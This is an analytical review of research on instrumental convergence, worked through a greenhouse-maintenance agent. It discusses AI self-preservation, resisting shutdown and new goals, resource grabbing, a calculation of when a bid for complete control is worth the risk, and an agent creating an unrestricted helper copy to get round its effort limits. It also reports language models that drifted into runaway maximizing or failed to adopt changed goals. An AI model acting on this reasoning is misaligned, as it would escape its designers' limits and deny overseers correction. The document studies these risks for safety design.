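The calculations so far assumed a known goal, keeping a greenhouse between 18 and 22 degrees. Researchers have also tried to predict what capable agents will do when we know almost nothing about their goals. If their conclusions hold for nearly every goal, they should hold for maintenance goals too.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that harmless goals don't guarantee a harmless AI, because advanced systems will share certain "drives" unless their designers counteract them. These include drives to protect themselves, keep their present goals and gather resources.

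Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis. The thesis is that some intermediate aims would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

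Bostrom also considers agents whose goals are as limited as the grower's. A superintelligence that cared only about one small volume of space could still use the rest of the cosmos to run computers that plan how to manage that space and to build ever stronger defences around it. An agent told to make 32 paperclips could use unlimited resources to check that it had made 32. In the greenhouse, if each doubling of the agent's resources halved a hazard of 0.001 an hour, the tenth doubling would still lower the hazard by about one in a million an hour, and an agent that gave up nothing by expanding would make that doubling.

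The example assumes that expansion takes almost no effort, which Bostrom expects once self-copying space probes exist. He adds that agents without such technology, or with rivals of similar strength, may find that more resources aren't worth the effort of getting them.

### Counting final options

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) stated the thesis mathematically. Their agent moves among a finite number of states, each with a reward, and follows an *optimal policy*, a rule for acting that earns as much reward as possible. By *power* they mean the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, which is close to Levinstein and Rushing's goal-agnostic power. They measure it by the reward an agent could go on to earn, averaged over many possible ways of assigning rewards. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state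 expects ½ per step. An agent that can pick the better of two states and stay there expects ⅔, and one that can pick from three expects ¾.

One result by Turner and colleagues concerns agents so far-sighted that only the long-run average reward matters to them. Such an agent's early choices matter only because they determine which final states it can still reach. Turner and colleagues proved that for most ways of assigning rewards, the optimal policy leads to the larger set of final states. Shutdown usually counts as a single final state, so under most assignments the optimal policy avoids it.

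Suppose the greenhouse agent must sign with one of two suppliers. The first would fix the greenhouse in climate A permanently. The second would let the agent choose climate B, C or D, also permanently. If the four climates have different rewards and we shuffle those rewards at random, climate A will have the highest reward a quarter of the time, and one of B, C or D will have it three-quarters of the time.

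The general proof uses swaps of this kind. If an assignment of rewards favours A, swapping A's reward with B's, C's or D's produces an assignment that favours the second supplier. "Most" therefore means most ways of shuffling a given set of rewards among the states, and the result holds for any such set.

### The same count for upkeep

The simplest kind of maintenance goal divides the four climates into good and bad, without ranking them from best to worst. There are 2⁴ = 16 ways to divide them.

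| Climates in the good set | Number of goals | Second supplier strictly better | First supplier strictly better | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **1** | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| **2** | 6 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| **3** | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **4** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | 16 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

Suppose each climate is in the good set with probability q, independently of the others. At q = 0.5 all 16 goals are equally likely, so the second supplier is strictly better for 44% of goals, the first is strictly better for 6%, and they tie for the other 50%.

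For other values of q, the second supplier is strictly better with probability

(1 − q)(1 − (1 − q)³),

because A must be bad and at least one of the other three good. The first is strictly better with probability q(1 − q)³. A loose goal, which accepts most climates, has a high q. At q = 0.9 the second supplier is strictly better for 10% of goals and the first for 0.1%, while about 90% are ties. So a loose goal usually gives the agent no reason to prefer more options, although in the few cases where it has a preference, that preference is almost always for more.

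The theorem still holds for these goals, but it is less informative. Turner and colleagues count a choice as optimal if at least one optimal policy makes it, so a tie counts for both choices. At q = 0.9, signing with the second supplier is optimal for 99.9% of goals, and signing with the first for 90%.

A tie doesn't make the agent safe, because the agent has no reason to avoid the larger branch either. If it settled ties by tossing a coin, it would choose the second supplier 55% of the time at q = 0.9. That is much less than the 75% we get when all the rewards differ, but the agent still tends towards more options.

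A more important difference is that people usually ask an agent to maintain something that is already in good condition, so the present state isn't a random draw. Suppose A is the greenhouse's current climate and the grower is happy with it. Knowing this is enough to reverse the bias, because the second supplier can then never be strictly better, while the first is strictly better whenever B, C and D are all bad, which happens 12.5% of the time at q = 0.5.

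This reversal requires that the agent can keep climate A for certain. If all four climates are in range but each has a different hazard, the ties disappear. If we don't know which climate is safest, we should expect it to be B, C or D three times in four, as before. But counting goals doesn't measure how much the agent gains from the safest climate. An agent that can repair failures may gain very little.

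### Taking from regions the agent doesn't care about

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) addresses resources more directly. Its model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its actions can use up or produce resources. The agent's score is the sum of the scores for each region's final state. The agent is *indifferent* to a region if nothing that happens there affects the score.

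Some plans yield resources at no permanent cost, as solar panels repay the energy that went into making them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call such a plan a *cheap lunch* and prove three theorems about it:

1. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with an optimal plan, then at least one optimal plan takes resources from the region.
2. If those resources also make possible a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every optimal plan takes resources from the region.
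3. The same is true if the agent cares about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

The second theorem has a short proof. A plan that takes nothing from the region can do no better elsewhere than the best result possible without the region's resources. By assumption, some plan that uses those resources does better there, and the agent loses nothing in the region itself by following it.

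Their example is a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it permanently and releases one unit of energy, or spend one unit to flip a bit. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. If those regions have enough 0s to flip, the agent burns every bit, except perhaps one, in any region it is indifferent to.

We can replace this with a maintenance goal. Let the greenhouse be a row of 10 bits, and let the good set be every row with at least eight 1s. If the greenhouse starts with nine 1s, the agent already has the best possible score, so the second theorem doesn't apply. By the first theorem, stripping the neighbour's land is an optimal plan, but leaving it alone is also optimal. If the greenhouse starts with five 1s, the agent has to change three 0s. It can get two units of energy by burning its own two spare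 0s, but it needs a third from elsewhere. Once it has that unit, it has no further use for the neighbour's bits.

The Bit Universe has no disturbances, but an agent doing upkeep has to deal with them continually. Suppose a draught turns one of the greenhouse's 1s into a 0 every day. After using up its spare bits, the agent needs one unit of energy a day from outside, and a neighbouring region of 10 bits would last it ten days. So endless upkeep can require endless resources, but only as fast as disturbances do damage. Whether the agent takes resources from its neighbours depends on whether it has another supply.

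Benson-Tilsen and Soares argue that plentiful energy elsewhere would not make a powerful AI leave us alone, because a maximizer would take that energy and ours too, unless it would lose more by taking ours than it gained. This argument is much weaker for an AI whose goal is upkeep. Benson-Tilsen and Soares put the sunlight on a square metre of land at around 10 million joules a day. A greenhouse that needed 10 kilowatts of heat around the clock would use 864 million joules a day, or the sunlight from about 90 square metres if none were lost. The agent maintaining the greenhouse would want more land than that only as a reserve, while a maximizer would still have a use for it.

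### Useful to have or worth pursuing?

Critics of instrumental convergence mostly attack Bostrom's step from "this would help" to "agents will pursue it". Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* gives the example of becoming a billionaire, which would help with many aims but may not be worth the time and the risk of failure. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* argues that we also need an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If it means raising the probability of success, an agent that already has a 99.9% chance of success can promote its goal by at most 0.1 percentage points. Both objections are stronger when maintenance is going well, because extra resources then add little.

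One of Gallow's examples applies less well to maintenance goals. An agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to stop and gather resources, because that would delay the milk. The greenhouse agent is under no such time pressure, so while the temperature is in range, it could accumulate money or computing power without neglecting the plants.

Gallow tests the thesis by giving an agent random desires. Every way the world could turn out, including what the agent itself does, gets a random value that is independent of all the others. In any one-off decision, such an agent is as likely to prefer leaving the electricity grid alone as taking it over. Gallow does find three biases:

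- **Towards acts that leave less to chance.** This bias is weaker for upkeep, since an agent with a range to maintain doesn't mind chance inside the range. A coin toss between 19 and 21 degrees is as good as a certain 20.
- **Towards keeping its present desires.** Suppose an agent will choose between two prizes, but could first change its desires so that it would always take the first. Keeping its desires leaves two possible results to choose from and changing them leaves one, so a random agent keeps them two times in three. The greenhouse agent has a firmer reason if it cares about the old range and the grower wants to give it a new one.
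- **Towards choices that allow more choices later.** Suppose an agent sees one of ten prizes each day, and can either take it and end the game or wait for the next. The first prize is the best of the ten only one time in ten, so a random agent waits 90% of the time.

The last bias resembles the result for far-sighted agents, but Gallow shows that it isn't a bias towards survival. Suppose the agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play a round of Russian roulette and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Roulette leads to more choices, so an agent with random desires is biased towards playing. This objection fails for the greenhouse agent, which always takes the safe option if its death would let the plants freeze. Its goal therefore supports a stronger prediction of self-preservation than a count of options does.

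Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) also dispute the bias towards keeping desires. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, they argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. If they are right, a greenhouse agent could accept a new target without being irrational. That would weaken the prediction that the agent must resist a new target, but it wouldn't show that the agent will accept one.

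### What rearranged goals can tell us

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, divides the thesis further into three claims: power might help with many goals, many agents might pursue it, and many might pursue it so far that they would permanently disempower humanity. Only the last claim supports the fear of catastrophe. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank, even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which can seek power without destroying every competitor.

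Like Thorstad's point about requests to stop, these examples are reassuring only for an agent that cares about something besides its task.

Thorstad makes three objections to the theorem about final options. The first is that it concerns shutdown and keeping options open, whereas the danger comes from agents that accumulate resources at other people's expense. Turner and colleagues conjecture that the two are linked. The objection is stronger for upkeep, because an agent in a well-supplied greenhouse may have no use for more resources. The part about shutdown is also less secure, because if a reliable thermostat takes over when the agent stops, the final state "shut down" is in the good set.

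His second objection replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as one in which the agent only counts sheep. The agent can enter Dreamland but never leave it. If Dreamland is large enough, the counting argument implies that most goals favour going there. Defenders of the argument can accept this, which would mean that we could make AI safe by offering it a Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sensible agent would see that Dreamland's states are all much the same, which would mean that counting states was never a good guide to what agents want.

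For maintenance goals, the second answer is right. Suppose the first supplier's equipment includes a radio that will play one of 100 songs for ever. Climate A now corresponds to 100 final states, against three for the second supplier. If each state had its own random reward, the best state would be one of the first supplier's 97% of the time. But the grower's goal depends only on the climate, so the 100 states are either all good or all bad, and the radio doesn't make the first supplier any more likely to be the better choice. To apply the theorem to a maintenance goal, we have to count final states as different only if they differ in the variable being maintained.

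The third objection is that an agent acts on its own goal, not on shuffled versions of it. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 didn't avoid the reverse values by luck. The number of shuffled goals matters only if training could easily have produced them. A shuffled greenhouse goal might treat 5 degrees as good and 20 as bad, but the grower would notice that on the first day. More plausible mistakes are closer to the intended goal, such as keeping the thermometer's reading in range by warming the sensor. We can't infer from the theorem how likely those mistakes are or whether they would lead to power-seeking.

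Defenders can reply that an agent may behave well during training and still have a goal that goes wrong in new situations. Thorstad accepts that this happens but doubts that capable models will get their goals catastrophically wrong. He asked GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused on moral grounds. This is weak evidence about maintenance goals, because an agent that gives the right answer about an obviously terrible plan could still gain control in many small steps while looking after a greenhouse for ten years.

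### How much risk is power worth?

Tarsney defends part of the thesis against both critics. The earlier theorems assume particular kinds of reward or environment, so he works with any finite *decision tree*, a diagram of choices and chance events that ends in outcomes. Each position in the tree lets an agent bring about a certain set of *lotteries*, or probability distributions over outcomes. One position confers more power than another if it offers all the other's lotteries and more. An agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the extra lotteries extend the set in every direction, as when more money makes an agent better at everything, practically every agent with any preferences will choose it.

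Gallow thinks such a claim is uninteresting if it follows from how we define power. Tarsney replies that his results matter in practice, because an agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will accept some loss or risk to reach it.

For upkeep we can calculate how much. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0, and let v be the value the agent expects if it carries on as it is. Suppose a bid for complete control would guarantee success if it worked, but has a probability p of ending in failure. The bid is worthwhile only if 1 − p > v, or

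p < 1 − v.

If the greenhouse agent cares about the share of time in range and expects 99%, it should accept at most a 1% risk. If it must run for 10,000 hours without failing, and its hazard is 0.001 an hour, then v is about 0.005% and almost any risk is worth taking. If it can already guarantee success, it should accept no risk. Tarsney's strongest result doesn't cover this case, because it assumes the agent can't make any set of outcomes certain from its starting position.

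With the same greenhouse and equipment, an agent can be cautious or desperate, depending on how it scores the job.

Tarsney also proves a limit on his own approach, which is that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with random goals are more likely to choose. With the four climates, for example, whether it is more powerful to rule out one climate or to make one more likely depends on the goal. One position lets the agent rule out any one climate, leaving the other three equally likely. Another lets it raise the chance of any one climate to ½, leaving ⅙ for each of the rest. If three climates are good, the first position guarantees success and the second gives a 5/6 chance. If only one is good, the first gives a ⅓ chance and the second gives ½.

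Tarsney calls an agent "easy to please" if it finds most outcomes nearly as good as possible. Such an agent mainly wants protection from the few worst cases. An agent whose maintenance goal allows a wide range is often easy to please, so the limit matters less for maintenance goals. We can predict that the agent will value insulation and backup generators more than being able to set an exact temperature. It might also value influence over the grower if it thought the grower could cause one of the worst cases.

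In practice most choices gain some options and lose others, so Tarsney thinks power rankings may often be of little use for predicting behaviour. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, most of which would be tempted by it unless the drawbacks were very large or their prospects were already very good. An agent that can already maintain something reliably has very good prospects, but an agent whose job would be ruined by a single failure usually doesn't.

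Power in his sense also doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. If friends are ordering a pizza and each would happily go along with any suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. Two agents could likewise each have complete control of their own greenhouse without conflict, provided there was enough fuel for both. The grower and the agent share one greenhouse, so they conflict when they want different temperatures and neither will defer.

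## Do tolerance ranges, effort costs and multiple targets remove the incentive?

How much an agent gains from power depends on how it scores its job, which a designer can change. The designer could give the greenhouse agent a temperature range instead of an exact target, let it stop at 99% certainty, penalize effort, or give it several targets to balance. Some of these changes reduce the incentive to keep preparing for trouble, while others barely affect it.

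### Targets that penalize excess

Pihlakas (2025), in *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, argues for goals based on *homeostasis*, the process by which a living body keeps variables such as its temperature within healthy limits. Eating twice the normal amount doesn't make up for a lack of water, and it is bad for the animal even as nutrition. Pihlakas wants AI agents to have several goals of this kind at once. Each goal has a target, and the agent loses points for being above it as well as below. A simple version of the score is

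−Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − tᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is the present level of variable i, tᵢ is its target and wᵢ is its importance. Because the formula squares each error, an error of 4 costs sixteen times as much as an error of 1.

Suppose the greenhouse is 4 degrees too cold and its humidity is 4 percentage points too low. The agent has 6 units of electricity, and each unit can raise the temperature by 1 degree or the humidity by 1 percentage point. The table shows the loss (the score without its minus sign) when both goals have a weight of 1.

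| Units for heating | Units for humidity | Temperature error | Humidity error | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | **0** | −4 | −4 | 32 |
| **3** | **3** | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| **4** | **2** | 0 | −2 | 4 |
| **6** | **0** | +2 | −4 | 20 |

An even split is best. If the agent moves the last two units from the humidifier to the heater, the loss rises from 4 to 20. Overheating adds 4 points and drier air adds the other 12. If the agent had more electricity, it would have no reason to use it all, because 8 units on each would overshoot both targets by 4 and bring the loss back to 32.

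If the score instead added up degrees and percentage points, every way of dividing the 6 units would earn the same total. If heat counted even slightly more than humidity, the agent would put all 6 units into the heater.

Pihlakas expects an agent with homeostatic goals to rest once it has met all its targets, instead of looking for further improvements. He also suggests making "be agreeable" and "avoid harming the human operators" two of the goals, so that they act as a partial off switch.

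The post lists several unsolved problems. An agent that tried to keep its goals balanced at every moment might run back and forth between food and water and get too little of both. A goal that the agent can't achieve is a more serious problem, because it always remains the furthest from its target and could take up all the agent's effort. If the humidifier broke and the humidity stayed 40 points too low, one more point of humidity would reduce the loss by 40² − 39² = 79, while correcting a 1-degree temperature error would reduce it by only 1. The squared score is best at zero and can get worse without limit. Pihlakas concludes that an agent must sometimes give up on a target.

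### Present errors and future ones

Whether an agent stops acting once it meets its target depends on whether its score includes future errors. A thermostat responds only to the current temperature, but the score of an agent that plans ahead may include errors it expects later.

Suppose the temperature and humidity are both exactly on target, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the heating will fail tonight and the temperature will drop by 15 degrees. The expected loss is 0.001 × 15² = 0.225, the same as from a constant error of about 0.47 degrees. So an agent that minimizes expected loss still has a reason to act when both variables are on target. Squaring the errors strengthens this incentive, since a 15-degree error counts 225 times as much as a 1-degree error.

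Pihlakas acknowledges part of this problem in an addendum to the post, where he says that some instrumental goals, such as accumulating money or building guarantees against future risks, could still have no upper limit. His answer is *diminishing returns*, where each additional safeguard is worth less than the one before, so an agent with several goals should turn to whichever it has neglected most. He applies this to safety measures too, because an agent with too strong a safety constraint might use all the universe's resources to verify that it was safe.

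Diminishing returns stop the agent from reducing risk further only when it has a better use for its resources. On a night when electricity is plentiful and every variable is on target, a tiny reduction in risk may be the best use left.

### The paperclip bin

A commenter on the post made a related objection, using the example of an AI that wants exactly 100 paperclips in a bin and nothing else. The AI finds every thought and action mildly unpleasant, so it doesn't build a fortress around the bin to make its success slightly more certain.

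However, the lazy AI could rent time on a server and run a copy of itself with the code for laziness removed. The copy would work tirelessly to raise the chance of keeping 100 paperclips in the bin to 99.99%, then to 99.9999%. To the original AI, this is a small benefit for almost no effort. The commenter compared the AI to someone who wants to get out of debt but can't concentrate well enough to hold down a desk job, and so takes a stimulant.

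Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, and added that people might also build a strongly optimizing agent out of laziness. He considers homeostasis only one of several properties that a safe agent needs. But he disagreed with several parts of the example.

He argued that creating the helper has a downside for the agent, because the agent would be accountable for what the helper did. Accountability would discourage an agent that cares about obeying the law or about the harm its helper might cause, but the AI in the example cares only about the bin. Legal liability would influence it only if a penalty threatened the paperclips, and even then it might want a helper that could prevent the penalty.

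Pihlakas also thought that nobody should give a powerful agent only one goal. An agent with many goals should build a helper that considered all of them and stopped strengthening the walls when something else mattered more. This works only if the agent counts harm done by its helper as its own loss and its goals cover the kinds of harm the helper could do. The commenter had already pointed out that an agent with a helper can have both lunch and a fortress. Several goals restrain an agent partly by competing for its time, and a helper removes much of that competition.

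Another reply was that homeostasis means aiming for a target instead of making a quantity as large as possible, which is different from being lazy or sloppy. The agent in the example does have a target number of paperclips, but it maximizes the *probability* of having that number, so it always prefers a higher chance of success.

Finally, Pihlakas asked what the paperclips were for. If someone ordered them, they will probably take them away, so there is no need to keep 100 in the bin forever. This reply changes the example from a maintenance goal into an achievement goal. It doesn't work as well for the greenhouse, because the grower wants the temperature to stay in range. Even there, an agent that understood that the grower wanted healthy plants at a reasonable cost would have no reason to build a fortress, but its restraint would come from understanding the grower, not from having a target.

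Pihlakas (2024) designed a set of test environments, *From homeostasis to resource sharing*, and proposes a future experiment in which the main agent could create two types of helper, one aligned and one a runaway optimizer, and would have to learn to create only the aligned type. This would test whether an agent can learn which helper is safe, but the commenter's AI might know which one is safe and still prefer the other.

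### Limits on the target, confidence and effort

The example shows why it matters what a designer limits. A limit on the target defines which outcomes are good enough, and a limit on confidence sets how likely success has to be. A limit on effort or side effects makes the agent give something up for each further reduction in risk.

Suppose the greenhouse has a 10% chance of missing its target at some point this winter, and each backup system divides that chance by ten. The first backup reduces the risk by 9 percentage points, the second by 0.9, the third by 0.09 and so on. If a successful winter is worth 1 and a failed one 0, the value of the nth backup is

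0.9 × 10⁻ⁿ.

The table shows how many backups the agent would install under different limits, assuming that it can always build another.

| Limit | Number of backups |
|---|---|
| **No limit except an exact target** | No end |
| **A wider range, which lowers the initial risk to 1%** | No end |
| **Stop at 99% confidence** | 1 |
| **Each backup costs the agent 0.005 in effort** | 2 |
| **A helper lowers the effort cost to 0.000001** | 5 |
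| **A helper lowers the effort cost to zero** | No end |
| **Each backup costs 0.005, whoever installs it** | 2 |

A wider tolerance range makes failure less likely, which lowers the value of each backup, but never to zero. The range alone therefore doesn't stop the agent from installing backups, though it reduces the number when combined with another limit. With an effort cost of 0.005, the agent would install one backup instead of two, and with a 99% confidence limit it wouldn't install any.

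The confidence limit stops the agent from adding more backups, but the designer has to say what period it covers. A 99% chance of success in each of ten winters gives about a 90% chance of succeeding in all of them. To be 99% confident about all ten, the agent needs to reduce the risk to about 0.1% a winter, which takes a second backup. If the job never ends and the hazard stays constant, no number of backups is enough.

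A confidence limit also doesn't determine which plan the agent chooses. A backup generator might give a 99% chance of success, and so might taking over the electricity grid. If the agent only has to pass the threshold, both plans are acceptable. The designer needs something else, such as a penalty for side effects, to make it choose the generator.

The agent may also keep trying to become more certain that it has reached 99%, as Bostrom's paperclip maker does when it keeps checking its count. A designer can avoid this by applying the limit to the agent's overall estimate of the chance of success, including any doubt about whether the generator works. Once that estimate reaches 99%, the agent has no reason to check again. It would have a reason to keep checking if its goal were to maximize the probability that the true chance of success was at least 99%.

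The effort cost works as long as the agent can't avoid it, but its effect also depends on how much is at stake. If the plants were ten times as valuable and the effort cost stayed the same, the agent would install three backups instead of two. A lazy agent might therefore do a lot of work to protect something important, even without a helper.

Penalizing the agent for every backup, whoever installs it, removes the incentive to delegate the work to a copy that has no effort penalty. For the same reason, a limit on side effects should cover everything that happens because of the agent, including what its helpers do. Pihlakas suggests adding goals such as minimizing side effects, keeping future options open and maximizing human autonomy. Under these goals, taking over the grid would score much worse than buying a generator, even if both protected the greenhouse equally well.

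However, someone has to decide how to measure side effects, and an agent might cause harm that the measure leaves out. Keeping side effects close to zero is also a maintenance goal. An agent could use ever more resources to make sure it never caused any harm, as Pihlakas warned could happen with safety checks. The designer would need to limit that use of resources too.

### Agents that couldn't learn when to stop

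These limits help only if the agent follows them. Pihlakas tested whether agents could learn homeostatic goals in a grid world where they could move within a 5-by-5 area. In one environment, eating always earned points. In a second, agents could also lose points for having too little or too much food in their bodies. A third added the same penalties for drink.

He used three standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, which learn from rewards by trial and error, and made three versions of each with different neural networks. For each version, he trained 100 agents for about a million steps each and tested every agent for 100 episodes of 400 steps. The language model GPT-4o mini had one learning episode and one test episode in each environment. The layout of the world changed between episodes.

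| Average score | Random actions | Best learning algorithm | GPT-4o mini | Handwritten rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Food, no upper limit** | 0.85 | 19.88 | 19.95 | 19.90 |
| **Food, with a healthy range** | −90.75 | −90.68 | −92.75 | 8.20 |
| **Food and drink, with healthy ranges** | −181.76 | −182.10 | −185.50 | 16.12 |

The best agents were excellent at collecting food when more was always better, but did about as badly as a random agent when they had to keep it within a range. The handwritten rules did well in all three environments, so the tasks were possible. Keeping the layout fixed helped only a little, raising the best average score for food with a healthy range to −72.91.

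These results show that writing a bounded goal into the score doesn't guarantee that an agent will learn it. They don't show why the agents failed, because the average scores combine the penalties for eating too little and too much. The environments still awarded points for eating, so the agents had to learn when the penalties outweighed those points. The handwritten rules are closer to a thermostat because the right response is built in.

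### Language models that drifted into maximizing

Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, removed the grid and gave language models similar tasks in text. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ten times each on every task. Each run lasted 100 steps, and the model could see earlier messages from that run but not from other runs.

In the simplest task, each model had to keep one level in a simulated body close to a target. At each step it saw the level and chose how much food to consume, while random changes pushed the level up or down. It couldn't choose a negative amount, so if the level was too high, it had to consume nothing and wait. Small deviations carried no penalty. Both models largely succeeded at this task.

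The models did much worse with two levels to maintain, even though the levels were independent and the model could consume as much as it liked for each. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept both levels near their targets of 100 for about 40 steps, then began consuming too much for the second level, which was 227 above its target when the run ended. In another, it consumed more and more, reaching 325 units in a single step. By then the second level was nearly 11,000 above its target, while the first was only 6 below.

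Claude 3.5 Haiku also let one level rise too far in some runs. In one run, it responded almost mechanically, choosing only 0 or 7 for each level. Sometimes a model stopped correcting a level that was drifting from its target, and in one run it neglected both levels.

The single-target task was a useful comparison because it showed that the models could understand a target and wait when a level was too high. In another comparison task, more was always better, but with diminishing returns. The model could divide 10 units between two objectives at each step, and the instructions explained that each unit was worth less as an objective's total grew. Some runs also included an explicit hint to balance the totals.

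The hint improved performance but did not eliminate the problem. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini began with an even split, but by the sixth step it was giving all 10 units to the second objective. It continued until the end, finishing with totals of 125 and 1,105. Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly favored one objective in a run without the hint, finishing with 1,076 and 154.

Pihlakas and Kuriakose don't report what share of runs failed. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta explain in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes* that averages would hide the patterns that interested them, because failures began at different times and affected different objectives. They annotated individual runs by hand and published the raw data. Some runs succeeded throughout, but once a model started to fail, it usually didn't recover. With only ten runs per model and task, even an exact count of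 failures would give only a rough estimate of the failure rate.

The experiment doesn't show that the models were seeking power. The simulation had no rivals, no off switch and no future emergency to prepare for. Consuming 325 units at a step made the model's score worse, so a competent agent with the same goal would have stopped. The concern is that a model can start with a maintenance goal and later act as though it had a maximization goal. A limit on the original target would then no longer protect anyone.

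Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. Training might have taught the models to treat more as better by default, or to add up objectives in a way that makes it acceptable to neglect one of them. The models might also copy patterns from their own earlier answers, which would fit the run in which consumption rose 5 units at a time from 15 to 325. But another version of the *BioBlue* abstract says it is still unclear why this happened only with more than one objective.

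Researchers could easily test the copying explanation by repeating the task without showing the model its earlier steps, since each new message contained the information it needed. If the runaway consumption disappeared, a designer might be able to prevent it in the greenhouse agent by providing only the current readings and a short record of what the agent needs to remember. Pihlakas and Kuriakose also ask what would happen if the models saw the levels but not the rewards. According to the instructions, rewards depended on both the change in the body and the action taken, which may have made consumption itself look valuable.

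### Do newer models have the same problem?

Both models in the experiment date from 2024, and much more capable ones have replaced them. Three Laws, the research group that published the blog post about it, had not listed a repeat with newer models by July 2026. The closest evidence comes from studies of *goal drift*, in which an agent gradually moves away from the goal it was given.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested agents that traded shares in a simulation. The agents had to maximize profit, while messages and news encouraged them to reduce emissions instead. GPT-4o mini drifted from its goal over 30 steps. GPT-5.1, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B showed almost no drift.

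This suggests that newer models may not share some of the older model's failures, but the experiment didn't test whether they can hold a target. The traders' goal was already to maximize something, so the experiment couldn't detect a change from maintaining to maximizing. It may also have been too short, since the drift in the *BioBlue* run that ended 227 above the target began after step 40.

The newer models did worse when they took over from an agent that had already drifted. Menon and colleagues gave them the history of a 30-step run by GPT-4o mini and let them continue for another 10 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently followed the original goal. In another version, where the goal changed partway through the run, several models invested new money correctly but didn't sell shares the previous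 agent should already have sold.

A greenhouse agent could make a similar mistake if it took over from one that had let the humidity rise too far. It might stop adding moisture without opening the vent to remove the excess. To meet a maintenance goal, an agent has to correct the present state as well as act sensibly from then on.

Menon and colleagues also changed an agent's instructions after 15 steps, from maximizing profit to minimizing emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to adopt the new goal. The GPT and Gemini models adopted it reliably, and Claude did much better when it could reason before answering. Accepting new targets is an important part of Pihlakas's proposal, but an agent may fail to accept them because the old goal fills its history, even if it has no desire to protect that goal.

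*Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that don't detect when they have done enough. They commonly keep searching for information they have already found. In systems with several agents, one that checks answers may repeatedly reject answers that already meet the goal. This resembles Bostrom's paperclip maker repeatedly checking its work, though the usual result is wasted effort or a failed task.

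The older experiments therefore show one way an agent can fail to hold several targets, but not how often current models would fail that way. Better models may also make the choice of limits more important. Menon and colleagues warn that agents that resist drift could be harder to correct, and that agents' difficulty pursuing goals over long periods currently reduces the risk of deception and manipulation. A reliable greenhouse agent would be less likely to overheat the plants by mistake, but if nothing limited how much certainty it pursued, it would also be more likely to keep adding backups year after year.
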